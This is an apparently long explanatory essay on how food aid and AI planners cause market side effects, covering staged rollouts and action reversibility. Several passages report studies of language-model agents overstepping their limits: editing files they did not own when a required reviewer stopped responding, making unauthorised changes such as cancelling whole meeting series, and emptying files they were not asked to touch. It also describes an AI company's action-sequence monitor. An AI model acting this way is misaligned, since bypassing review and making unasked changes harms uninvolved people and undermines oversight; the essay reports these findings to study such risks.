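*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tested a penalty for one kind of harm. Two language-model agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase. One agent often needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the rules required asking a reviewer. When the reviewer stopped responding, the file's owner often made the change as a favour. Some of these favours broke software belonging to teams that had no agent present. Those teams, like farmers outside an aid programme, were harmed by an exchange they had no part in.

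The researchers added the penalty as a rule in the agents' instructions and did not change their training. Agents earned 10 points for each test of their own work that passed. Under the penalty, every agent present also lost 10 points for each failed test of an absent team's work, and the agents saw a running record of these losses. The researchers ran 20 sequences of ten tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In every task, the obvious change would break an absent team's software, but there was a safe alternative.

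With the penalty, the agents did favours in 70.5 per cent of tasks, down from 77.5 per cent, and the share of favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. Harmful favours halved from 68 to 34 out of 200 tasks, while safe ones rose from 87 to 107. The penalty therefore did more than reduce the number of favours. In one case, an owner who had previously raised a limit for every team added a separate setting for the team that needed it. But the penalty also had a drawback like the one in the grain example, since in another case the owner stopped making a change that had been safe.

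Telling the agents what damage they had done worked about as well as fining them. When they lost no points but were told exactly which edit had broken which test, 20.7 per cent of their favours did harm, and they did favours in 87 per cent of tasks. The fined agents also learned that they had caused damage, so it is hard to say how much the fine itself achieved. With only 20 runs of one model in each condition, the drop in cooperation could be due to chance, but the drop in harm is probably too large for that.

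Claude Sonnet 5.5 did almost no harm even when it faced no penalty. In the main experiment, which mixed risky and safe tasks, at most 1.4 per cent of its favours on the risky tasks hurt an absent team, compared with 25 to 75 per cent for the other three models. It did fewer favours than most of them, but it also often found the safer alternative by itself.

This penalty worked in a case where a general one would do poorly, because the researchers had written tests for what each absent team needed. A relief agency could do something similar by recording prices in isolated markets and penalising the planner for harm to farmers there. But there would not always be a safe alternative for the planner to find, because the same fall in price that helps buyers hurts sellers.

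## Whether an AI planner can foresee market side effects

An impact penalty can deter a planner from sending a harmful shipment only if the planner predicts the harm before ordering the food. For several of the harms linked to food aid, somebody already knew enough to warn of them, though often not the person placing the order. Farmers' and traders' responses to the plan itself are much harder to predict, because nobody has seen them yet.

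### What a planner would have needed to know

| Reported harm | What would have given warning | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid arriving at harvest in Africa** | How often deliveries run late, and by how much | Agencies and shippers |
| **Cheaper sorghum in southern Somalia, 2000** | Grain prices on both sides of the Ethiopian border | Traders who crossed it |
| **Falling cereal prices in Malawi, 2002–03** | The margin of error in the harvest forecast, and how much maize merchants had ordered | Forecasters and merchants |
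| **Aid maize selling below import parity in Mozambique** | The cost of importing maize, and who would stop growing or trading it at a lower price | Importers and farmers |

An average delivery time is not enough to predict whether food aid will arrive before a harvest. Food that the World Food Programme bought directly in 2025 took three and a half months to arrive on average, according to WFP's *Update on food procurement* (2026). Suppose an agency orders grain 125 days before the harvest, and delivery takes 105 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20. On average, the grain arrives almost three weeks before the harvest, but about one delivery in six arrives after the harvest has begun.

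An agency can also make the forecast easier by buying food in advance. The World Food Programme has a facility that buys food before country offices ask for it, and that food took only 33 days to arrive. An agency with such stocks could therefore order about two months later than one without them.

Grain also crosses borders, but a planner may model only the country receiving the aid. A planner that modelled only Ethiopia in 2000 would have recorded the aid as eaten there and had no reason to check sorghum prices in Somalia.

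Even an accurate price forecast is of little use to a planner that lacks data on how many families are net buyers of food and how many are net sellers. The planner also needs data on whether families who receive aid sell more of their own crops, as some in Ethiopia may have done.

### When the plan changes people's behaviour

Suppose a district is 100 tonnes short of maize every year. Before any aid, merchants brought in 60 tonnes a year and people went without the other 40. A planner fitted to records from that period predicts that merchants will bring 60 tonnes again, so it sends 40.

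But the merchants hear about the aid. They have always brought in 60 per cent of whatever shortage they expected, and they now expect a shortage of only 60 tonnes, so they bring 36. The next year the planner lowers its forecast of the merchants' imports to 36 tonnes and sends 64.

| | Aid sent | Merchants expected to bring | Merchants bring | Shortage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before aid** | 0 | – | 60 | 40 |
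| **Year 1** | 40 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| **Year 2** | 64 | 36 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| **Year 3** | 78.4 | 21.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

The planner's forecast is wrong by 24 tonnes in the first year, 14.4 in the second and 8.6 in the third. The error shrinks every year, and the district's food supply improves. By the tenth year the planner is sending over 99 tonnes and the merchants have almost disappeared. Anyone who judged the planner by its forecasts or by the number of people fed would think it was learning well.

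A planner given the merchants' rule would calculate that each extra tonne of aid adds only 0.4 tonnes to the district's food. It might then spend the money on something else, such as making transport cheaper. If that led merchants to cover 80 per cent of the shortage instead of 60, people would have another 20 tonnes to eat, as much as 50 tonnes of aid would add.

The planner cannot learn that rule from records made before the aid. If the shortage is always 100 tonnes, merchants who always bring 60 tonnes and merchants who bring 60 per cent of the expected shortage produce the same records. Neither more data of the same kind nor a more powerful model would help. The planner needs records from years or places in which the amount of aid varied, preferably for reasons unrelated to the harvest, as in the Mexican experiment.

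Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people's expectations change. Similarly, a model fitted to harvests from before the aid will miss any cut in planting by farmers who now expect aid.

### What the World Food Programme's tools optimise

The World Food Programme (WFP) already plans with optimisation software. According to WFP, its main tool for designing rations, Optimus, had served 44 operations by April 2025. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes how Optimus works. Staff set targets, such as meeting all of people's nutritional needs, buying 30 per cent of the food locally or delivering within three months. The program then finds the cheapest plan that meets them, choosing what goes into each month's ration,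 where to buy each food and how to transport it.

To meet people's needs in full, the ration must satisfy this condition for every nutrient l:

Σ v_kl × R_k ≥ n_l

Here R_k is the daily amount of food k in grams, v_kl is how much of the nutrient each gram contains, and n_l is the daily requirement. Most of the cost that the program minimises has the form

Σ c × F

where F is the number of tonnes that the plan buys or moves at each step and c is the cost per tonne.

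Staff enter the purchase price, c, beforehand. It can vary by month but not with the amount the plan buys, so it stays the same up to the limit on what each supplier can provide. The model does not include farmers who sell grain near the distribution point, so in the model a delivery cannot lower the price they receive.

Suppose an agency buys 500 tonnes of maize at $300 a tonne in a closed market that normally sells 5,000 tonnes. A model with fixed prices puts the cost at $150,000. With the elasticities used earlier, the purchase raises the price by 12.5 per cent, so the agency pays $168,750, which is $18,750 more. Other buyers pay the sellers about $176,000 more for the maize they still buy than they would have at the old price. If staff corrected the price, the model would get the agency's bill right but still leave out the cost to other buyers, because its total includes only what the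 agency pays.

The program takes account of price changes from other causes, but not of changes its own plan would cause. During the drought that El Niño brought to southern Africa in 2016, Peters and colleagues tested how the best plan would change if food became more expensive. At the prices of the time, the cheapest plan bought 29.7 per cent of the food outside the region. That share rose to 40 per cent if local and regional prices went up by a tenth, and to 78 per cent if they doubled.

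Minimising cost can still protect farmers by accident. Peters and colleagues built an extension that chooses between food and cash for each place and month. Cash tends to be cheap after a harvest, when local food costs little, which is also when shipped food harms farmers most. In remote markets where food is expensive, the extension would tend to choose shipped food, which lowers prices most in such places. In a test on data from Mali, the extension cut costs by 13 per cent. Part of that saving came from poorer diets, since places that switched to cash met only 73 per cent of nutritional needs on average, compared with 100 per cent where people received food.

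Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the economic effects of choosing food or cash are "notoriously hard to measure", and they leave managers to judge how much extra demand a local market can absorb. This division of labour is sensible if somebody makes that judgement well.

The agency has since added one side effect, carbon emissions, to Optimus. WFP's *Update on food procurement* reports that country offices can now weigh emissions alongside cost, delivery time and nutrition. In Haiti, this helped the agency cut the emissions from buying food for one programme by 5 per cent without making the plan worse in other respects. Emissions are easy to add to the model because, like costs, they can be entered as a fixed amount per tonne.

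In the model, a price effect would have to grow with the size of the purchase and differ from market to market, which commercial optimisation software can handle. The obstacle is finding out how strongly each market responds to aid, which few agencies routinely measure in remote markets. Peters and colleagues built Optimus on data that the agency already collected for other purposes, because humanitarian tools that need special data often fail after the pilot.

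Newer tools cover other parts of the job. SCOUT, which WFP describes as "optimization AI", plans where to buy and store food, but only for the journey as far as the receiving country. It has cut emergency planning from two weeks to one day. Route the Meals, according to WFP, makes deliveries within a country more efficient. HungerMap Live uses AI to track hunger, and allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026) describes how it helps WFP place resources in Somalia before conditions worsen. A SCOUT user in West Africa says its plans consider "market capacity", but none of these descriptions mentions a forecast of how a delivery will change local prices.

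People therefore have to supply that forecast. According to an independent evaluation published by WFP (2026), market assessments guide the agency's choice between food and cash, and it tries to buy in countries with surpluses and time its purchases to avoid disrupting prices. But the evaluation found that the agency's digital tools were fragmented and that country offices had little guidance on balancing cost, timing and risk. A planner in a hurry could easily optimise what the software measures and give less thought to effects on the market.

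### How current agents handle side effects

An agent built on a language model could in principle do better than Optimus, since it can consider effects that nobody wrote into a formula. Its training data may include research on food aid. But tests of such agents suggest that they often change things they shouldn't while doing ordinary work.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user authorised. A program compares this list with what the agent did, so an agent can finish the task and still fail the test. For example, it might cancel one meeting as instructed and then cancel the whole series.

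The 11 models completed 89.2 per cent of the tasks but made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate of unauthorised changes was 21 to 22 per cent where records were linked, as in a recurring meeting or a customer's email with a matching support ticket, and 9 to 11 per cent in the other tasks. By model, it ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The models that completed the most tasks did not consistently make the fewest unauthorised changes.

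Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. The models had instructions to ask a question if a request was unclear, but in 38.8 per cent of those tasks they changed something anyway. A stricter rule about seeking confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An aid agency would face a similar choice, since a planner that stops to ask about every shipment may deliver some of them too late.

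SABENCH measures whether an agent stays within its permissions, which is a different skill from foreseeing the effects of a permitted action. The shipments that worried Schultz were authorised. An AI that plans grain shipments could get a perfect score on a test like SABENCH and still sharply lower the price farmers get for their harvest.

VeriHarm-Bench (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing foresight because it checks for damage. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can be run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent avoided the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change.

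The four coding agents completed 95.1 per cent of the 150 tasks, but only 37.0 per cent without causing the harm that the test looked for. These figures do not show how often agents cause harm in normal use, because Chen and colleagues altered ordinary tasks until a weaker agent did damage, and then kept the best examples. The result does suggest that stronger models still cause harm in situations where weaker ones did. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 25 tasks and judged 84 per cent of them fair tests, so some of the recorded harms may be debatable.

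A World Food Programme evaluation found that country offices often gave out the food with the earliest expiry date first. An AI planner told to let nothing expire could meet that target by handing out old grain at harvest time. This would prevent waste, as instructed, but harm farmers, whom the instructions did not mention.

Office and coding tasks are nevertheless weak evidence about grain markets. An agent's actions in these tasks have immediate effects that a program can check in records, and the software does not react to the agent's plans as traders might. *Task Success Is Not Enough* warns against applying its figures to other kinds of work. A better test would give a planner the details of an aid delivery, ask it to predict prices in nearby markets for the next year, and compare the predictions with what happened. The deliveries would have to be recent, because the results of older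 ones may be in the model's training data.

### Agents in a simulated market

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested agents in a market where others do respond to their actions. Five simulated firms, each run by a language model, sold the same product for a year. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Every day the firms set their prices and ordered stock, and each customer looked at a few firms and bought from the cheapest.

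When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt after undercutting one another until they were selling below cost. The survivors then raised their prices to more than three times unit cost. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better, with 67 per cent bankrupt, while every firm run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between Gemini and Claude is large.

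Instructions to keep prices above cost helped in some settings. But when customers could compare all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms failed whichever model was used, even when all five had the instructions.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by rewarding it for keeping the market healthy. Market survival rose from 21 to 87 per cent. Among rival firms without the training, survival rose from zero to 68 per cent, because the trained firms no longer dragged prices down. This suggests that developers can train an agent to take account of its effect on others. But the rivals were fixed copies of the original model, so they could not learn to exploit the trained one.

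The trained firms settled on a price of about $2, twice the cost of a unit. The part of the researchers' market-health score labelled "welfare" measures whether the market survives and leaves out what customers pay. In a food market, a planner trained on such a score might protect sellers in ways that harm poor buyers.

Relief agencies could cause a similar collapse without competing for profit. Suppose five agencies each plan to send 20 tonnes to the closed district that eats 1,000. Each agency's planner correctly predicts that its own shipment would lower the price by 1.5 per cent, which seems harmless, but together the shipments would lower it by 7.5 per cent. Each planner needs the others' plans to predict the combined effect, which is one reason it helped to put a single organisation in charge of sales in Mozambique.

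The problem could get worse if the agencies all use the same AI model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider a market in which AI agents buy things for people and sometimes choose badly. The mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. The mistakes of planners built on the same model would probably not be independent. If the planners all overestimate the shortage in one district, they will all send food there.

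AI may also change how traders respond to aid. Hadfield and Koh point out that slight differences between human and AI behaviour can have large effects once everyone in a market has adjusted to them. The direction of these effects is also uncertain. They describe experiments in which simpler pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without any agreement, the opposite of what most firms did in Agent Bazaar. If grain merchants start setting prices with AI, estimates based on decades of human trading may become less reliable.

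### Did donors fail to foresee the harm, or accept it?

Better forecasting would have prevented much of the harm from food aid only if ignorance was the main cause. Malawi fits that explanation if, as Oxfam argued, donors overreacted to the forecast of a shortage. Economists also disagreed for decades about whether aid reduced harvests. An official who had read Seevers's low estimate for India could reasonably have decided the risk was small.

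But there are signs that donors could foresee harm when they wanted to. Congress protected American exporters from the start, but it did not require a check for harm to local farmers until 17 years after Schultz's warning. Six years after auditors told American agencies to look at markets after food sales, the agencies had still not required anyone to monitor them.

Managers in Mozambique changed how they sold food after learning that earlier deliveries had lowered prices, which suggests that ignorance had been part of the problem. But the American agencies' slow response to the auditors suggests that they had other priorities, though a shortage of staff or money could also explain some of the delay.

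The direction of forecasting errors would be stronger evidence. Honest forecasters should overestimate the fall in prices about as often as they underestimate it. If approved plans nearly always did more damage than forecast, either the forecasters had an incentive to be optimistic or the approval process favoured optimistic forecasts. Nobody can run this test on most American food sales because the agencies did not evaluate the markets afterwards.

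Officials who arranged hurried emergency shipments had little time and poor data, so ignorance probably explains more of that damage than interests do. Interests probably matter more in programmes that continued for decades after economists and auditors had described the risk. Some donors may also have foreseen the harm and had a good reason to proceed. In a famine, cheaper food saves lives, and a fall in some farmers' income may be acceptable, particularly if somebody compensates the farmers.

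If ignorance is the main problem, the planner may be the best forecaster. It has the details and timing of the planned aid, and it can revise its forecast whenever the plan changes. The agency should then spend its money on price records from remote markets, surveys of merchants, and trials that measure how people respond to aid.

If conflicts of interest are the main problem, a better forecast from the same planner will achieve little, just as charities judged their own sales poorly because they had a stake in them. An independent forecaster should publish a forecast before the decision. The forecast will not help if the sponsor is free to ignore it, so a person or body answerable to the affected farmers and buyers should have some power to delay the plan.

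Fining forecasters for their mistakes is not a substitute for independence. Suppose a charity may sell its food only if it predicts a price fall of 5 per cent or less, and it privately expects 8 per cent. After the sale it must pay a penalty of

k × (f − x)²

where f is the fall it predicted, x is the actual fall in percentage points and k is the size of the fine. If the actual fall varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 4, predicting 5 leads to an average penalty of k × (4² + 3²), or 25k. With k at $1,000, the charity expects to pay $25,000 for its false forecast. It would still come out far ahead if the sale raised $1 million for its projects.

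An honest forecast of 8 per cent would stop the sale, so nobody would learn whether it was right. An independent forecaster has the same problem. If it is too cautious, it could block useful shipments for years without producing any evidence of its mistake, whereas the errors of a forecaster that is too relaxed would show up in falling prices, as long as somebody recorded them.

An independent assessor may also not know when a shipment has changed or been delayed, so its forecast can go out of date, as USAID's independent market studies could. A reasonable compromise would be for the planner to share its data and forecast with an independent body that makes a separate forecast and keeps the price records. The two should preferably use different AI models, because an assessor with no interest in the shipment could still approve a harmful one if it used the same model as the planner and misjudged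 the merchants in the same way.

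## Introducing a large plan in stages

Two independent forecasts can both be wrong about how farmers and merchants will respond to something new. A sponsor can find out through staged deployment, which means starting small, watching what happens, and expanding only if the results meet conditions set beforehand. But the side effect on a market depends on how many people the plan reaches, so a small first stage may not reveal harm that the full plan would cause.

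### What a small pilot misses

In the closed district where people eat 1,000 tonnes of grain, 100 tonnes of aid lowered the price by 7.5 per cent. A pilot with one tonne would lower it by 0.075 per cent, or 15 cents on maize that costs $200 a tonne. That drop would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price changes.

A larger pilot can also miss the effect on prices. Researchers often choose recipients by lottery and compare them with neighbours who weren't chosen. But both groups shop at the same market and face the same prices, so comparing them won't reveal a fall in price, however large. The comparison may also understate the benefits of food aid, because neighbours who buy grain gain from the lower price.

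A planner also cannot predict the effect of a full programme by multiplying the effect of a pilot. Suppose the district normally imports 40 of its 1,000 tonnes, and recipients again eat 40 per cent of the aid on top of their usual food.

| Aid (tonnes) | Surplus at the old price (tonnes) | Merchants' imports (tonnes) | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | None |
| 50 | 30 | 10 | None |
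| 100 | 60 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 150 | 90 | 0 | 6.25% |

A pilot with 50 tonnes would pass any test based on prices, even though merchants' imports would have fallen by three-quarters. An agency that counted lorries as well as recording prices would see this drop and know that the next 50 tonnes would affect the market differently from the first.

### Whole markets in Kenya

Researchers have to introduce a programme across whole markets, and vary how many people it reaches in each, to measure its effect on markets. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, did this with cash in 653 villages in Siaya, a poor rural county in western Kenya. They sorted the local administrative areas, each with 10 to 15 villages, into 68 groups. A lottery assigned 33 groups to high intensity, where two-thirds of villages received money, and 35 to low intensity, where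 one-third did. A second lottery picked the villages.

In each chosen village, the charity GiveDirectly paid every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households. Each received roughly $1,000, or 75 per cent of what such a household spent in a year, in three instalments over eight months. In the programme's peak 12 months, the payments came to about 16 per cent of the chosen villages' annual output.

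Surveyors visited all 61 markets in and around the area every month for at least two years and asked three sellers for the price of each of 70 products. The money reached villages in random order, so the researchers could compare each market's prices before and after money arrived nearby, adjusting for the season.

Prices rose by 0.1 per cent on average. Even in the month when the most money arrived around a market, the estimated rise was below 1 per cent. A year and a half after the payments began, people who had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as recipients had. Much of this gain came from wages, because local businesses sold more and paid their workers more. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of aid raised local income by about $2.50.

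The design also showed how easily a simpler trial could have underestimated the programme's effect. Comparing villages that received money with villages that did not puts the rise in recipients' spending at $294 a year, adjusted for local prices. The estimate is $339 when it accounts for money that went to other villages nearby. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, so the programme also affected people in the comparison villages.

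Egger and colleagues tentatively suggest that prices stayed flat because local businesses had time to spare. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner waiting for grain can serve another customer without raising the price. Spare capacity doesn't help farmers who lose customers to shipped food, so the result is better evidence about cash than about food shipments.

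It may not apply to remote places either. Siaya is densely populated, and the main road from Mombasa to Kampala runs through the study area. By contrast, Gadenne and Singhal cite research from the Philippines in which cash raised prices enough to worsen the nutrition of some children whose families received no cash. The Kenyan study would also have missed a price rise that spread evenly across the area, though the effects it did find were very local. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, so it is reassuring that the team filed its analysis plans in advance.

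### How many villages a trial needs

A trial that compares two groups of villages needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

villages in each group. Here σ is the standard deviation of prices between villages, and δ is the change that the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size.

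If σ is 10 per cent, detecting a 4 per cent change takes about 98 villages per group, and detecting a 1 per cent change takes about 1,570. By the same reasoning, the Mexican experiment, with its standard error of 2 percentage points, had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall only if it was at least 5.6 per cent.

Adjusting for earlier price records can reduce the number of villages needed, by roughly half if last year's prices have a correlation of 0.7 with this year's. Shared markets increase the number needed. If the 98 villages all buy their grain in 20 markets, the trial may have closer to 20 independent observations than 98.

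By the same calculation, harm that is rare but severe is hard to detect. In the earlier example of an agency with 200 markets, a 30 per cent fall in the ten cut-off markets averaged only 1.5 per cent across all 200. Detecting that average would take about 700 markets per group, several times as many as exist. A smaller pilot might not include any of the cut-off markets. If the agency picks 10 markets at random, the chance that it picks none of them is 59 per cent. It would need to pick about 50 to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one.

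But a fall of 30 per cent is three times the ordinary variation between villages, so comparing a handful of isolated markets that receive aid with a handful that don't would be enough to reveal it. The agency should seek out isolated markets and study them separately. This works only if the agency knows which feature makes a market vulnerable. Isolation is a good guess for food aid, given the evidence from Mexico and Ethiopia. For a new kind of plan, nobody may know the feature, and the only protection then is to watch every market as the plan expands.

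### A rollout for a grain planner

If an AI planner were to distribute maize in those 200 markets, it should expand the program one or more market areas at a time, each consisting of a market and the villages that shop there, rather than by family or single village. In the first stage, 30 areas might receive maize while another 30 serve as a comparison. The maize would go to a third of poor families in half of the areas receiving it and to two-thirds in the other half, to show whether the effect grows faster than the amount of aid.

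Someone other than the planner should assign the areas to groups by lottery, with five of the cut-off markets in each group. If expansion depends on good results, a planner that chose its own test areas could get those results by picking the areas with the best roads.

With 30 areas in each group, the trial could reliably detect an average price fall of about 7 per cent, or 5 per cent after adjusting for earlier prices. That is not very sensitive, so the agency should also record how much grain merchants bring in, along with the prices of maize and of the crops people eat instead of it. Agencies already collect similar records in Kenya's refugee camps, where REACH (2025), a humanitarian research group, surveyed 238 vendors in 12 markets. But that survey takes place every three months, which is too infrequent to catch a price collapse at harvest.

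Surveyors also need to visit people outside the programme, because such people received much of the benefit in Kenya and are likely to bear most of the harm from food aid. They should include farmers who sell grain, families who buy it, and merchants. Price records alone may not show that a farmer has given up maize.

The agency needs to set the stopping rule's numbers before the first delivery. Suppose it compares the price change in each area with the average change in the comparison areas, and that the difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the rule is triggered whenever prices in an area have fallen 10 points further than in the comparison areas, monthly checks across 30 areas would produce about eight false alarms a year. Requiring two such months in a row would reduce this to about one every six years, provided that chance variation in one month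 is unrelated to variation in the next. In practice it usually persists for a while, so false alarms would be more common. Waiting for a second month also slows detection. A real fall of 15 points would trigger the stricter rule within the first two months only 71 per cent of the time.

Each stage should last at least until farmers have planted again. For example, deliveries might begin in February, with planting in April and the harvest in September. Prices may respond by March, but an agency that expanded then would be acting before any farmers had changed what they planted. Waiting for the harvest is better still, though with one harvest a year, a four-stage plan would take about four years.

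A short trial would also understate the effect of a permanent programme if farmers didn't expect the aid to last. Farmers who think a food programme will end in a few months have little reason to plant less. GiveDirectly told the Kenyan recipients that they would get no further payments, which made sense for a one-time grant. For food aid, the agency could instead promise to supply the trial areas for two or three seasons.

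Introducing a plan in stages is more complicated with an AI planner than with human planners, because developers often replace their models. A new model may order grain in different amounts or at different times, so the old model's success in a stage is weak evidence that the new one will succeed. An aid agency could test both models on the same past cases and repeat a stage if their plans differ greatly.

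### Stopping changes the market too

A stopping rule may not put the market back as it was, because people adapt to a plan while it runs. In the district where merchants cover 60 per cent of whatever shortage they expect, they bring only 13 tonnes in the third year of aid. If the agency cancels that year's delivery after the merchants have placed their orders, the district is short 87 tonnes, compared with 40 before the aid began. If the agency warns the merchants in time, and they still have the lorries and credit, they bring 60 tonnes again and the shortage goes back to 40.

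The aid cuts of 2025 showed how ending support can hurt a local market. In August the World Food Programme, short of money, stopped giving equal rations to everyone in Kakuma, a camp of about 300,000 refugees in Kenya, and cut off about a third of them entirely. allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, written by researchers who work in the camp, describes shops that lost customers, struggled to keep stock and in some cases closed. One shopkeeper said the agency's transfers had paid for about 90 per cent of what he sold. The article draws on interviews and argues against the new system, so it is weak evidence of how many shops were affected.

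Better data exist for an earlier cut in the same camp, from $17 to $13 per person a month. Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck followed 622 households through it with monthly interviews. The share eating one meal a day or less rose from about 43 to 51 per cent, according to the Refugee Studies Centre at Oxford. *The welfare and general equilibrium impacts of aid cuts* (2025) reports that food prices fell because refugees had less to spend, and that this reduced the harm. But shopkeepers had been selling food on credit against the next payment, and when the payments shrank, many stopped. Monitoring only prices would have shown food getting cheaper and missed the loss of credit.

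Ending food deliveries should raise prices, since less food reaches the market. allAfrica's *Sudan Hunger Crisis Deepens As Aid Cuts Collide With Crop Failure* (October 2026) reported soaring prices in East Darfur after cuts to food aid. But the harvest there had also failed almost completely, so nobody can tell how much of the rise the cuts caused.

The closure of USAID is the largest example. The stop-work order of January 2025 left no time to wind anything down. Nicolini and Sabatini (2026), in *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown*, report that shipments stopped at ports and advice to farmers ended mid-season. They compared African areas that had received more American aid with areas in the same countries that had received less. Satellite images showed that night-time lights, a rough measure of economic activity, dimmed within 10 kilometres of the agency's project sites. The effect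 faded with distance and was undetectable at 25 kilometres.

Night-time lights dimmed as soon as American aid was lost, but hunger took longer to build. In 27 countries, the share of people in a food emergency rose in areas that had depended on American humanitarian aid, and it rose more in the second six months than in the first. Nicolini and Sabatini think local partners were at first using up stored food. An agency that stopped a programme and checked for damage three months later could therefore miss most of it. Night-time lights are also a poor measure of how subsistence farmers are faring. The study covers the loss of many kinds of aid at once, although humanitarian aid accounted for much of the effect on both lights and hunger.

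Withdrawing aid suddenly may also be more dangerous than making the same cut slowly. Defense One's *USAID’s abrupt shutdown increased violence in Africa, study shows* (2026) describes research that found roughly 10 per cent more conflict events and combat deaths after the closure. It adds that well-planned reductions do not motivate armed groups in the same way.

A stopping rule should begin with the mildest response. The agency can stop adding new areas, which takes nothing from anyone. If prices keep falling, it can hold back or redirect the grain it still controls. If it has to end the programme, it should tell farmers before they plant and merchants before they order, and keep recording prices for at least a year.

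Money can run out before any stopping rule applies. *How vegetable growing is helping refugees cope with aid cuts* (Nandudu, 2026) reports that the World Food Programme has ended food aid for 63 per cent of refugees in Uganda, more than a million people, because donors gave less. A sponsor should start a stage only after setting aside enough money to end it gradually.

### Which actions a planner can take back

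If stopping can do harm, a planner needs to know before it acts how much of the action it could undo. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi proposed in *Can You Undo It?* that developers sort AI agents' actions into five classes of reversibility. They were writing about software tools, so the table adds an example of each class for a grain planner.

| Class | Meaning | Example for a grain planner | Suggested rule |
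|---|---|---|---|
| **R0: no effect** | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading price records | Act alone |
| **R1: restorable** | The agent can put the old state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Editing a private draft of a delivery schedule | Act, then notify |
| **R2: compensable** | A known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Placing an order with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
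| **R3: hard to recover** | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Sending a ship that only the port authorities can divert | Ask every time |
| **R4: irreversible** | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Telling merchants that aid is coming | Never act alone |

An action is classed by its least reversible effect, and any action the system does not recognise counts as R4. Although the message in the last row of the table moves no grain, merchants may cancel their own orders on the day they hear it, and a correction a month later will not restore those orders.

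The classes are hard to apply. Waghmare and Sufi listed 536 tools with a class for each, and one of them then reviewed 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the list, and nearly all the others were higher. The right class for a grain order also changes over time. The order may be compensable when the planner places it, hard to recover once the ship sails, and irreversible once families have eaten the food.

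The proposal's most useful result for markets is about how to undo a change. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file, somebody else then changed another paragraph, and the system restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work every time. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, which kept the later work. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged.

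People in a market make commitments based on current prices, so restoring an earlier price may not undo the effects of changing it. Suppose a planner lowers the price of maize from 100, then buys maize until the price returns to 100. The recorded price will be the same as before, but a merchant who agreed to deliver maize at the lower price may now have to buy it for more than they will be paid. The planner would need to find out who had acted on the lower price, and a saved copy of the market's earlier state would not include that information.

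*Small agents should know what their tools do* is stricter and treats any action that reaches other people or moves money as irreversible. By that definition, nearly everything a relief planner does would need approval, and an official who has to approve hundreds of orders a day will soon stop reading them. It would be better for people to approve each stage and its budget, and to let the planner act freely within them until it reaches a step it could not reverse at a known cost. The budget should limit the total effect on each market, because a thousand deliveries that each look easy to reverse may together put a merchant out of business.

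### Staged release at an AI company

AI companies already release some models in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial in which a limited group of staff used a model that can work by itself for long periods. The trial revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and gave users more control. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions, since each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

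This is good evidence that a limited release can find problems that tests miss. But the account is the company's own, and the company also decided when the model was ready to return. The pause probably caused little disruption, because only employees were using the model. It would have caused more if thousands of families had been relying on the model for food.

Stages of this kind control who uses a model, but they are usually too small or too short to show how it affects a market. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a restricted group of customers in June 2026, it hoped to make the model generally available within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). A few weeks may be enough to discover that a model helps hackers, but not to see whether farmers change what they plant. A limited release also resembles the one-tonne pilot. If one grain merchant in a hundred uses an AI system to set prices,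 the others will hardly notice, and developers would learn little about a market in which all of them use it. Developers could copy the Kenyan design by offering such a system to most merchants in some regions, a few in others and none in the rest.

### When waiting costs lives

A family that will run out of food next month can't wait for a planting season. In a famine, a staged rollout could kill more people than a fall in grain prices would, and withholding aid from a comparison group would be indefensible. Even ordinary delays do harm. *New research explores the impact of humanitarian aid cuts and delays*, from Oxford's School of Anthropology and Museum Ethnography, reports that late food deliveries in Kakuma cut the calories people ate by up to 15 per cent, and that food bought on credit cost 17 per cent more.

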